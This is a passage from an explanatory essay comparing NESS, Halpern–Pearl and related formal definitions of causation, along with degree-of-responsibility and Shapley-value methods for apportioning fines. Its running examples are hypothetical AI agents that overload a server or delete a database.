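His defence is that a court also has to find the conduct wrongful, and should test only the wrongful part. If a published limit allowed each agent 50 requests a second, the court would test only the 50 requests above it. The customer who sent one request did nothing wrong and owes nothing. Fumerton and Kress, who are otherwise critical, largely accept this. They note that when a railway switchman fails to prevent a collision, the fact that Bill Gates wasn't supervising him also passes the NESS test. They conclude that nobody should have expected a purely factual test to rule out many possible causes.

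This defence works well for railway switchmen, whose duties are clear, but less well for AI agents, whose duties are still unclear. Until those duties are clear, a regulator who uses the NESS test after a large outage may start with a list of thousands of contributors and no agreed way to shorten it.

### Writing the test as equations

Several researchers have tried to define the test using structural causal models, partly to settle what "sufficient" means. In 2004, Baldwin and Neufeld proposed a definition to correct the Halpern–Pearl definition, which tests whether the harm depends on an act while other variables are held at chosen values. They thought their definition better fitted the intuitions behind NESS. Beckers treats it as the first formal version of the test, but according to Halpern, the 2004 paper seems to withdraw their earlier claim that causal models could capture NESS.

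Under Baldwin and Neufeld's definition, whether an omission counts as a cause can depend on how an equation is written. Suppose a system blocks a payment only if two monitoring agents both flag it. Let A and B be 1 if each agent flags the payment, and let S be 1 if the system blocks it, so S = min(A, B). Neither agent flags a fraudulent payment, and it goes through. Either failure was enough to let it through, so both are causes under the NESS test. Beckers shows that, for an equation of this form, Baldwin and Neufeld's definition counts neither. But if we write the same relationship as 1 − S = max(1 − A, 1 − B), the definition counts both. A penalty shouldn't depend on which way an engineer wrote the equation.

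*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) offers a stricter notion of sufficiency. A set of facts is strongly sufficient if it still guarantees the harm after we add any other facts that were true at the time. In case 4, B's command no longer guarantees the loss once we add the fact that it deleted nothing (HB = 0), because the loss then depends on A. The test therefore counts A's command as a cause, but not B's. Halpern proves that the resulting test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that hold in the standard examples.

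Halpern's version gives the wrong result, however, when one agent acts as a backup for another. Beckers gives the example of a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. Similarly, an operator might set agent B to delete a database only if agent A hasn't done so. If A does nothing, B deletes it. B's command is plainly the cause, and even the but-for test identifies it as one, because the data would have survived if someone had blocked the command. Under Halpern's version, B's command isn't a cause, because the arrangement made the loss certain whether or not A acted. The empty set was therefore already sufficient, and B's command added nothing to it.

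Beckers solves this by applying the NESS test to one equation at a time. An act is a direct cause of a variable's value if it is a necessary element of a set that fixes that value through the variable's own equation. An act is a cause of the harm if a chain of direct causes leads from the act to the harm. In case 4, A's command causes HA = 1, and HA = 1 causes D = 1. No such chain leads from B's command, because HB stayed at 0 and did not contribute to D = 1. The test also gives the right result in the other example, where the backup agent's command is a direct cause of the loss.

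Chains can also identify too many causes. Suppose that in case 4 agent A had sent nothing, so that B's command deleted the data. A's silence is a direct cause of HA = 0. HA = 0 left the database intact, which is a necessary part of what made HB = 1, and HB = 1 caused the loss. The chain therefore counts A's silence as a cause of the deletion. Beckers calls the equivalent result about Suzy and Billy's rocks unacceptable.

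An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens avoids this by adding a counterfactual condition. The act must be a NESS cause, and there must be an alternative to it that would not have been a NESS cause of the same harm. A's silence then doesn't count as a cause, since sending the command would also have caused the loss. Unfortunately, A's act doesn't count as a cause in the original case 4 either, where A did delete the data, since A's silence would have led to the loss through B.

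Beckers' counterfactual NESS definition corrects both verdicts by comparing the routes to the harm. Under this definition, an act is a cause if it led to the harm along some route and an alternative act would not have done so along that route or any part of it. When A sends the command, it leads to the loss through HA. Silence would have led to the loss through HA and HB, and HB is not on the command's route, so the command is a cause. When A stays silent, the silence leads to the loss through HA and HB. The command would have led to the loss through HA alone, which is part of that route, so the silence is not a cause.

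This formulation probably isn't final. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) sets out six formal definitions of causal sufficiency and two of necessity, combines them into twelve definitions of causation, and recommends one. The definitions give different results mostly in cases involving backups, preemption or omissions. In a plain overload like cases 1 to 3, where each agent's requests go straight to the server, the direct version Beckers starts from identifies the same three agents as the informal test.

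### A list of contributors

The NESS test determines only whether an agent was a cause of the harm, but a penalty usually needs an amount. Agent A counts as a cause in each of the first three cases, although switching A off would have saved the server only in case 3. Wright argues in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) that causation, legal responsibility and ultimate liability are separate issues. This is a fair defence of the test, but someone still has to set the amount, either by a legal rule or by a graded measure that assigns each agent a number.

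The NESS test still identifies contributors when there are more of them than were needed to cause the harm. If agents overload a server, an investigator can start with everything that happened, which was enough for the harm, and discard conditions one at a time until discarding any more would leave a set that isn't sufficient. Every condition still in the set is a cause. If the server would have stayed up had none of the agents been running, the set must include at least one agent's requests. Running more copies of an agent can't defeat this procedure, because each copy that adds to the load counts as another contributor.

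## The Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation

The Halpern–Pearl (HP) definition modifies the but-for test by letting an investigator hold other facts fixed while applying it. An agent's act can then count as a cause even if the harm would have happened without it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. The versions give different results in cases 1 and 2, so a rule that tied penalties to "the HP definition" would have to specify which version.

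The definition concerns actual causation, the relation between particular events in one case. It covers claims like "Agent A's requests brought down the server on Tuesday", but not general claims like "Heavy traffic brings down servers".

### The three clauses

An investigator applies the definition to a structural causal model M and a context u, which fixes everything the model takes as given. The candidate cause is a set of one or more variables X with their actual values x, and φ is the harm. The expression [Y ← y]φ means that φ would hold after an intervention that set the variables in Y to the values y. According to Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

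- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- AC2: there is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′, such that [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ is true in (M, u).
- AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the act and the harm both happened. Under AC2, the investigator changes the act, holds some set W of other facts as they actually were, and checks whether the harm disappears. If W is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an HP cause. AC3 requires that the cause include nothing superfluous. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

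In case 4, A's command fails the but-for test because B's command would have deleted the data anyway. But B's command actually deleted nothing. If we freeze that fact (HB = 0) and take away A's command, the data survive, so A's command is a cause under this definition.

### How the versions differ

Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, an investigator may set the variables in W to any values, including ones they never had. In case 1, for example, the investigator can suppose that B and C sent nothing, and the server's failure then depends on A. This freedom needs a limit, because without one the investigator could suppose in case 4 that A stayed silent, and the loss would then depend on B.

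The two earlier versions therefore add a second check. Let Z be all the variables outside W, with actual values z. The 2001 version requires that

[X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ

for every subset Z′ of Z. In other words, with the act back in place, the harm must still follow even if we return any of the variables in Z to their actual values. B's command fails this check in case 4. If A is silent and B sends its command, returning HB to its actual value of 0 saves the data.

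Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which the 2001 version still counted too much as a cause. Their example involved a prisoner and two guns, but it works equally well with software. Agent 1 writes a script that would delete a database if agent 2 ran it. Agent 2 never runs it, and agent 3 deletes the database by another method. Agent 1's script is a cause under the 2001 version, because we can suppose that agent 2 ran the script and agent 3 did nothing. The 2005 version also requires the harm to follow under every subset of the supposed changes. If we stop agent 3 but leave agent 2 idle, the data survive despite the script, so the script is no longer a cause.

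The 2005 version has odd results of its own. Suppose one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted for the loser did not cause the winner's victory. But if the ballot also lists a third candidate, who gets no votes, the definition counts those two voters as causes. The definition lets us suppose that eight of the winner's supporters switched to the third candidate, which makes the count 9–2–8. If one of the loser's supporters had also switched to the third candidate, the winner and the third candidate would have tied 9–9.

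Halpern's 2015 version avoids this by holding the variables in W at their actual values. The extra check is then unnecessary, because putting the act back restores what happened.

| Version | Values allowed for W | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Any | The harm follows from the act with all of W at its chosen values |
| 2005 | Any | The harm also follows with only part of W at its chosen values |
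| 2015 | Actual values only | None needed |

### The verdicts on the four cases

| Case | 2005 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Server fails at 100 | A, B and C are each a cause | Only A, B and C together are a cause |
| 2. Server fails at 200 | A, B and C are each a cause | Each pair is a cause |
| 3. Server fails at 300 | A, B and C are each a cause | A, B and C are each a cause |
| 4. Two delete commands | A is a cause; B is not | A is a cause; B is not |

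Under the 2015 version, the cause in case 1 is all three agents' requests together. The server still fails if only A sends nothing, or if A and B both send nothing, because C's requests alone are enough. It stays up only if all three agents act differently. In case 2, stopping A and B leaves a load of 100, which the server can handle. Each pair is therefore a cause, and AC3 excludes the group of three because it contains a smaller group that already qualifies.

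In case 4, no choice of frozen facts makes the loss depend on B, because A's command deleted the data whatever B did. This result relies on including the variables HA and HB in the model. In the simpler model D = max(A, B), which omits them, each agent would be a cause under the 2005 version, but only the two together would be a cause under the 2015 version.

### Causes and parts of causes

Halpern calls each member of a joint cause "part of a cause". The distinction between a cause and part of a cause matters if a regulator may fine any agent whose act caused an outage. Under a strict application of the 2015 version, the regulator could not fine any individual agent in cases 1 and 2, much as under the but-for test. The agents caused the outage as a group, but they belong to three unconnected firms, and the group has no money of its own to pay a fine.

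The obvious solution is to fine every agent that is part of a cause. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his 2015 version, and Beckers reports that Halpern suggests in a later book that parts of causes be treated as what people ordinarily call causes. With that change, A, B and C all count as causes in cases 1 to 3, as they do under the NESS test.

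The two approaches agree in any simple overload where each agent sends either its full load or nothing. Suppose an agent belongs to a group just large enough to bring down the server, which makes it a NESS cause. If everyone outside the group stopped, the server would still fail, but if this agent stopped too, the server would stay up. The agent therefore belongs to a minimal set whose absence would have saved the server, and that set is a cause under the 2015 version. By the same reasoning in reverse, every agent in such a set is a NESS cause.

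The NESS test lists the same agents in all three cases. The 2015 version also gives the size of each cause, which is the number of agents that would have had to stop to prevent the failure. That number is three in case 1, two in case 2 and one in case 3. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents overloading a server that any ten could have brought down, each cause contains 991 agents. A regulator might well want to treat an agent in such a large cause more leniently than one that could have prevented the failure by itself, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility quantifies this difference.

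The 2015 version also does not count the customer who sent that server one request a second as a cause, because stopping 991 agents would have been enough without also stopping the customer. Wright's reading of the NESS test counted the customer as a cause, and the 2005 version would too if one of the agents could have sent 99 requests instead of 100.

But because of the same feature, an agent that contributed a great deal may not count as a cause. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, killing the fish. If 120 kilograms were needed to kill them, both companies are causes. If 50 were enough, only the two together are a cause. If 80 were enough, A is the sole cause under the 2015 version and B is not part of any cause, because A's 100 kilograms were enough to kill the fish alone and B's 60 were not. Under the earlier versions,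 as in Wright's pollution example, whether B is a cause depends on what other amounts A could have dumped.

Halpern isn't sure what the right answer is when 80 kilograms are enough, and he notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributor. He suggests using a measure of blame that accounts for what B knew about how much A might dump. That seems reasonable, but it means that a firm that produced three-eighths of the pollution would not be held responsible on the causal finding alone.

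### Where HP and NESS agree and disagree

How the Halpern–Pearl definition compares with NESS depends on the version of the definition. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, which introduced Halpern's formal NESS test, compares that test with the 2005 version and gives conditions under which a cause according to either one is also a cause according to the other.

A NESS cause is also an HP cause if the rest of the sufficient set would not have produced the harm under some different background conditions that could have occurred. The other potential causes must also not respond to anything else in the model, and the change in background must affect the harm only through them and the act. Conversely, an HP cause is also a NESS cause if the values that an investigator supposes for other variables could have arisen by themselves under different background conditions, and if the NESS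 test is relaxed so that a set needs to guarantee the harm only in the actual background and that alternative one. Cases 1 to 3 meet these conditions because any agent could have been idle for its own reasons and none reacts to the others.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* gives an example in which one participant controls what others do. Voter A's vote is enough to elect a candidate. B's vote is also enough if two scanners both record it, but A will tamper with the scanners, setting them to zero, if A doesn't vote for the candidate. Both vote for the candidate. Under the 2005 version, the two scanner readings are a cause only when taken together, while under the NESS test each is a cause by itself. An AI agent that supervises two others could create the same structure.

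Halpern's NESS test also has trouble with conditions outside the model. Suppose officials would call off an election in bad weather, but the weather is fine. A decisive vote is an HP cause of the result but not a NESS cause, because no set of votes guarantees a winner in all weather. Halpern concedes that this arguably shows a problem with his version of the NESS test.

In *A Causal Model Checker for Legal Cases*, Liepiņa, de Lima and colleagues (2026) describe software they wrote to apply several definitions of causation to the same equations. They tested the 2015 form of HP on six cases, and it differs most clearly from the NESS test in four of them.

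| Facts as modelled | HP (2015) | Plain NESS | Stepwise NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker is exposed to asbestos by three firms; any two exposures are enough for cancer | Each pair of exposures | Each exposure and each pair | Each exposure |
| Bush shoots a man dead; Dlugash then shoots the body | Bush's shot | Both shots | Bush's shot |
| A driver fails to brake; the brakes were defective anyway | The failure to brake | The failure and the defect | The failure to brake |
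| A soldier shoots a prisoner; his sergeant would otherwise have done it | The soldier's shot | Neither man's conduct | Neither man's conduct |

Stepwise NESS requires a chain of NESS causes from the act to the harm, much like Beckers's chains of direct causes. The software did not test pairs under stepwise NESS.

The asbestos model, a simplified version of the English case *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, has the structure of case 2. Liepiņa and colleagues mark the HP result as incomplete because the court held all three firms liable and HP identifies only pairs of firms as causes. If parts of causes are counted, HP gives the answer they favour in all four rows, while plain NESS gives it only in the asbestos case. This favours HP, although the models are small and the researchers chose the equations.

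Liepiņa and colleagues conclude that none of their definitions is right in every situation, and that lawyers should pick the one that suits the case. This may be sensible for analysis, but it would be risky as a basis for penalties, because an operator can't predict whether its agent will count as a cause if an investigator can choose the definition after seeing the facts.

### The choice of model

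All HP verdicts are relative to a model, which Halpern counts as an advantage because it makes disputes about the model explicit. But two models can match on everything the agents could have done and still give different verdicts about causation.

Suppose that only A and B send requests in case 1, so that F = max(A, B). Under the 2015 version, the two are a cause only together. Now add a variable O for whether B brings the server down without A, and write

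O = min(B, 1 − A)
F = max(A, O)

This model makes the same prediction about the server as the earlier one for every combination of A and B. But if we hold O at its actual value of 0 and remove A's requests, the server stays up. A is now a cause and B isn't part of any cause, so B's operator would prefer this model.

Halpern discusses the same move in an example with lightning and a dropped match, and defends the result. He argues that someone who adds a variable tracking only whether the fire was due to lightning cares about that question, so the verdict should reflect it. That may be fine for someone investigating A alone, but not for someone dividing a penalty between A and B, because the choice of what to care about then determines who is penalised.

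Halpern's other reply, that the parties should argue about the model, is more helpful here. The equations above have the same form as those in case 4, where A's command prevents B's from having any effect. In case 4, the "not found" reply B received is evidence of this. In the present case, A's requests did not stop B's from reaching the server. A court could therefore require whoever adds a variable to the model to produce evidence of what it describes, in practice from the agents' records.

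Some disputes about variables are harder to settle. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. Under the 2015 version, flipping the switch isn't a cause of the arrival if the model has variables for whether each track is blocked. It is a cause if the model instead has variables for whether the train travelled along each track, because we can then hold fixed that the train didn't use the left-hand track, and without the flip it would never arrive. Both sets of variables describe the situation accurately. Likewise, if an agent sends a harmful file through one data centre when another would have served equally well, whether its choice of route counts as a cause of the harm depends on which variables the model includes.

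### What counts as normal

Halpern addresses the train problem by adding information about what is normal. The idea came from examples in which the equations alone can't determine what caused an outcome. In one, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Either the absence of poison or the antidote was enough for survival, so the equations match those of the forest fire in which lightning or a match was enough. Most people would say that the match helped cause the fire but that the antidote didn't help cause the victim's survival. Under the 2005 version the antidote is a cause, and under the 2015 version it is part of one, together with the absence of poison.

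*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* ranks every possible world, meaning every complete assignment of values to the variables. The most normal worlds have rank 0, and stranger ones have higher ranks. When applying AC2, an investigator may then consider only worlds at least as normal as the actual one. A world with poison in the coffee is less normal than the actual world, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

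Ranking also helps with omissions. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so every doctor is a but-for cause of his continuing illness. Halpern gives rank 1 to a world where the assigned doctor treats the patient, rank 2 to the actual world, where the assigned doctor does nothing, and rank 3 to a world where an unassigned doctor treats him. Only the assigned doctor's failure is then a cause. If 100 monitoring agents all failed to report a fault, the same ranking would identify the one negligent agent, as long as somebody had assigned it the job.

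A stronger reason to want a restriction of this kind for AI agents is that the definition can count a refusal to do harm as a cause of that harm. Suppose the soldier in the study by Liepiņa and colleagues instead refuses to shoot, and the sergeant kills the prisoner. Under the 2015 version, the refusal is a cause of the death, because if we freeze the fact that no bullet from the soldier hit the prisoner and suppose that the soldier fired, the sergeant holds back and the prisoner lives. By the same reasoning, an agent that refused to delete a database would be a cause of its loss if a backup agent then deleted it. A world in which the first agent sends the command and nothing happens is abnormal, so ranking worlds by normality should exclude this result. A separate finding about fault would also protect the agent, since refusing to do damage isn't wrongful.

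Judgements about normality can introduce unfairness as well as remove it. Halpern gives the example of a commuter who leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic. The traffic counts as the cause, not the failure to leave earlier. Now suppose that in case 3 agents A and B have each sent 100 requests a second for months, and C starts doing so today. If "normal" means usual, the worlds without A's or B's requests are less normal than the actual one, so only C counts as a cause. A and B are excluded only because they have been sending the same load for longer.

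Alternatively, "normal" could mean permitted. A published limit on requests would then determine what is normal, but the causal test would in effect be a test of fault. Causation and fault are harder to separate for omissions, because the example of the 100 doctors shows that for some omissions we need a standard of conduct to narrow the causes to a manageable list.

### Computation

To clear a single agent under the 2015 version, an investigator has to show that no choice of frozen facts makes the harm depend on that agent. Twenty other variables give about a million sets of facts to consider, and 1,000 give about 10³⁰¹.

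Halpern proves that deciding whether one variable is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete. One can quickly check a proposed set of frozen facts, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large model. If the candidate cause contains several variables, the problem is D₁ᴾ-complete, because one must also rule out every smaller group. The problem is harder in the worst case under the earlier versions, Σ₂ᴾ-complete for 2001 and D₂ᴾ-complete for 2005, because even checking a proposed W involves testing an enormous number of subsets.

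These results concern the hardest models, but many overloads are easy to analyze. If 1,000 identical agents send requests to one server, an investigator only has to count them. Cases are difficult when many different agents react to one another. On an ordinary laptop, Liepiņa and colleagues' software ran each HP query in the asbestos case in less than half a second, while one form of the NESS test took almost ten seconds. But that model had only eight variables, so we can infer little from these timings about an incident involving hundreds of agents.

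### Beckers's alternative

Beckers objects that Halpern and Pearl developed their definition by changing its clauses in response to counterexamples until the answers looked right. He doubts that this method can produce agreement, because there are too many examples and people have different intuitions about them. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to prove a definition right and can only show that it is useful.

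Beckers goes back to the idea behind NESS, which Pearl originally claimed to be making precise. He proves that the 2015 version is equivalent to one of his own twelve definitions, so it expresses a form of that idea. The 2001 and 2005 versions do not match any of the twelve. However, the 2015 version uses a weak form of sufficiency, in which a set of facts is sufficient if it leads to the harm when everything outside the set carries on as it actually did. In case 1, B and C carry on sending requests, so A's requests are never necessary.

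The definition he recommends uses a stronger form. An act is sufficient along a route if, perhaps together with other actual facts, it guarantees the value of each variable on the route and finally the harm, whatever happens off the route. The act is a cause if some alternative to it, combined with the same facts, would not have been sufficient along that route or any part of it.

In case 1, A's requests guarantee the failure whatever B and C do, but A's silence does not guarantee it. In case 2, A's and B's requests together guarantee the failure whatever C does. Each agent is therefore a cause by itself in the first three cases. In case 4, A's command guarantees the loss through HA. B's command could have guaranteed the loss only if the database had still been intact. It was not, so only A is a cause.

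These results are attractive to anyone who needs to identify individual agents, because they combine the reach of NESS with HP's treatment of preemption. Beckers reports that his definition also outperforms the HP versions on Halpern and Pearl's own examples and on six closely related ones. Still, he too relies on examples to choose among his definitions. His definition gives the same list of causes in cases 1 and 3, so a regulator would have to work out separately how many agents would have had to stop.

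### Agents that could have acted differently

Researchers who study groups of agents often define responsibility differently, holding a group responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy to prevent it. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect this idea with the 2015 HP definition. They turn a causal model into a game by separating the variables that agents control from those that belong to the environment. The agents then move in an order set by the model's equations, with each agent moving after those its action depends on.

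One example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The driver is distracted and there is an obstacle ahead, but the detector signals the assistant, which brakes. The car would have crashed if the detector had stayed silent, because the assistant would have kept driving, or if the assistant had ignored the signal. The detector's signal and the assistant's braking are therefore both causes of the safe outcome, even though the signal came first.

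Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's choice of actions is a cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to avoid that outcome, provided the other agents act as the causal model prescribes. They note that earlier work by Baier and colleagues established a similar connection only for but-for causes.

This gives the joint causes in the server cases a practical meaning. No single agent could have saved the server in case 1, but all three together could have, and in case 2 any two could have. The interpretation is less natural in case 4, because A could not have saved the data just by holding back. A counts as a cause only if we hold fixed the fact that B's command had no effect.

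The assumption about the other agents is also demanding. Suppose that in case 2, A and B had stopped, and C had noticed the spare capacity and doubled its requests to 200 a second. The server would still have failed, so A and B could not have saved it by stopping. To find the causes correctly, an investigator would need an equation for how C responds to the others, and could not write it from only a record of what C did that day.

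## Dividing responsibility into shares

A court that finds that agents A, B and C were each a cause of the $90,000 server failure still has to decide what each operator pays. Bruno Deffains explains in his introduction to *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) that under French law, wrongdoers who jointly owe a debt divide it according to the gravity of each one's fault and its causal role. A yes-or-no test like NESS can establish that an agent had a causal role, but not how large that role was.

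The two main ways to quantify responsibility for a harm are the degree of responsibility, which measures how close an act came to being decisive, and the Shapley value, which divides the loss among the agents.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on the act. An act that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, each voter's degree is 1/501. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

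In case 1, B and C would both have to stop before what happened to the server depended on A, so A's degree is 1/3. In case 2, only one of them would have to stop, so A's degree is 1/2. In case 3, it is 1. The table shows what happens if a regulator multiplies the $90,000 loss by each agent's degree.

| Case | Degree of each agent | Sum of degrees | Fine per agent | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
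| 1. Server fails at 100 | 1/3 | 1 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| 2. Server fails at 200 | 1/2 | 1.5 | $45,000 | $135,000 |
| 3. Server fails at 300 | 1 | 3 | $90,000 | $270,000 |

In case 4, A's degree of responsibility is 1 and B's is 0. B's command deleted nothing, so we don't have to change any other fact to make the loss depend on A. In the simpler model D = max(A, B), each agent's degree would be 1/2, so the degree depends on the model, as the HP verdict does.

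The degrees add up to more than 1 because they aren't shares of a total. Chockler and Halpern also use them to describe how well a system tolerates faults. If a component's degree of responsibility for the system's working is 1/3, the system can survive the loss of any two components. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. People may well hold each of three culprits fully responsible for one crime, but a court can't let the server's owner collect $270,000 for a $90,000 loss.

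In a simple overload the degrees never add up to less than 1. If the smallest group of agents that could have saved the server by stopping has s members, each of them has a degree of 1/s, so their degrees alone add up to 1. The total can be far higher. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, quote an example from the legal scholar Michael Green, in which 21 defendants each expose someone to five units of asbestos and 100 units are enough to cause lung cancer. If one defendant had stayed away, all the others would have been necessary, so each has a degree of 1/2, and fines set this way would total ten and a half times the loss. If five units had been enough, each degree would be 1/21 and the fines would equal the loss.

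So the total is highest when the harm only just happened. A regulator could defend that because each defendant came close to being able to prevent the harm. But defendants who behaved identically would pay very different amounts because of a threshold that perhaps none of them knew. The regulator could instead divide each degree by the sum of the degrees, which makes the fines add up to the loss. Every agent would then get a share of 1/3 in all three server cases, which removes the differences that the measure was designed to capture.

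### What the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern handle ignorance with a separate number, the degree of blame. It is the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that his rifle held blanks, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

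Suppose agent A knows that the others are sending requests but not how many the server can handle, and it considers cases 1, 2 and 3 equally likely. Its degree of blame is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or about 0.61. If it also sees a one-in-four chance that the server will handle all 300 requests, and splits the remaining probability equally among the three cases, its degree of blame drops to about 0.46.

An operator could exploit this by keeping its agent from learning anything about the server. The obvious remedy is to judge the agent by what it should have known. In the earlier example of the doctor who didn't know about a drug's fatal side effect, Chockler and Halpern put his degree of blame at zero given what he believed, but high if he should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. They leave lawyers to argue over which state of knowledge applies. With an AI agent,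 it is also unclear whose knowledge matters, since the operator may have read a published limit that the agent never saw.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a gain or loss that several parties produce together. If agents join in one at a time, the harm each one adds can depend on the order in which they join. An agent's share, called its Shapley value, is the average harm it adds over every possible order.

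Ferey and Dehez apply this to overdetermined harms. They write v(S) for the harm that would have occurred if only the agents in group S had acted wrongfully. With n agents in total and s in the group, agent i's share is

SVᵢ = Σ [(n − s)! (s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where the sum covers every group S that includes i. With three agents, the weight is 1/3 when i is alone, 1/6 for each pair, and 1/3 for all three together.

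In case 1, A adds $90,000 when it acts alone and nothing when anyone else is acting, so its share is 1/3 of the loss. In case 2, A adds the full loss only when paired with either B or C. Each pairing has a weight of 1/6, so A's share is again 1/3. In case 3, A adds the full loss only when B and C are both acting, which has a weight of 1/3. Each operator therefore pays $30,000 in all three cases.

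Like the NESS test, the Shapley value doesn't require the server's owner to prove the exact load at which the server fails. Its drawback is that it treats an agent that could have prevented the failure alone the same as one that couldn't.

Lando and Schweizer point out that the NESS test and the Shapley value use the same information, the difference an agent makes to each group. An agent passes the NESS test if it makes the decisive difference to at least one group, while the Shapley value averages the agent's differences over all groups. The but-for test uses only the difference an agent makes to the full group.

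### When one agent does more than the others

The two measures differ more when the agents are unequal. Suppose A sends 200 requests a second, B and C send 100 each, and the server fails at 200. A could have brought it down alone, and so could B and C together. All three are NESS causes. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because stopping one other agent is enough to make any of them decisive.

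We can calculate the Shapley values by going through the six orders in which the agents could have joined. A brings the server down in the four orders where it joins first or second. If A joins last, B and C have already brought the server down, and that order counts against whichever of them joined second. A's share is therefore 2/3, or $60,000, and B and C each owe 1/6, or $15,000.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use an example with this structure to criticise the degree of responsibility. A and B could have saved the server by both stopping, and so could A and C. A belongs to both pairs, but its degree is based on only one of them, so it equals that of B and C. Baier and colleagues instead use a version of the Shapley value, which takes every such group into account. They acknowledge that the degree of responsibility is meant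 to be comparable across cases, while their measure compares the agents within a single case.

The Shapley value has its own limitation, which appears if we keep the same loads and change only the server's capacity.

| Server fails at | Degree of responsibility (A, B, C) | Shapley value (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 200 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 300 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
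| 400 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

At 200, A could have caused the failure alone but couldn't have prevented it. At 300, A needed help to bring the server down, but the server would have survived without A. A's Shapley value is the same in both rows, but its degree of responsibility is twice as high at 300. This difference probably doesn't matter for dividing a bill, but a regulator deciding which agent to restrict would want to know that restricting A would have prevented the failure at 300.

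Neither measure is proportional to the number of requests sent. A sent half of the requests, so a court that charged by volume alone would bill it $45,000 in every row. Volume is much easier to measure, but charging by volume would also bill a customer whose single request made no difference.

### Which rules a penalty needs

Shapley proved that his is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. Ferey and Dehez give each of them a legal reading:

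- Efficiency: the shares add up to the actual loss.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- Symmetry: agents that make the same difference to every group pay the same.
- Additivity: if there are two separate losses, an agent's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

Shares of compensation must add up to the loss, a property called efficiency, because the victim should recover the loss and no more. Fines need not add up to the loss, so a regulator can base them on each agent's degree of responsibility instead.

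Any penalty that depends on causation needs something like the null player condition. It excuses the customer from the earlier example who sent one request a second alongside a thousand heavy users, because those requests never tip a group over the limit. But it doesn't excuse B in case 4, whose command would have deleted the database if A had sent nothing. B, like A, adds the whole loss when acting alone, so the Shapley value assigns each of them half. Yet B is not a cause under either the NESS test or the HP definition. Ferey and Dehez assume only that the parties are involved in the case, not that each was a cause. It seems safer to decide who the causes are first, and then use the Shapley value to divide the loss among them.

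Symmetry is reasonable when the agents are equally at fault, but when they aren't, a court will want to charge the worse offender more. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) use weighted Shapley values to account for both misconduct and causation, and show that no group of wrongdoers can object to the resulting judgments. In their 2016 work on successive injuries, they match these values to the American Law Institute's two-step approach, which divides damages by causation and then by responsibility.

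In an overload, though, the weights can lower a share they were meant to raise. Suppose A's operator ignored a published limit, and the court gives A twice the weight of B or C. Under the standard weighted formula, A's share rises to 1/2 in case 3, but it stays at 1/3 in case 2 and falls to 1/6 in case 1. A heavier agent tends to come later in the order, and the last agent to arrive pays in case 3, while the first pays in case 1. A simpler method is to multiply the ordinary Shapley values by the weights and rescale, which gives A half of the loss in all three cases.

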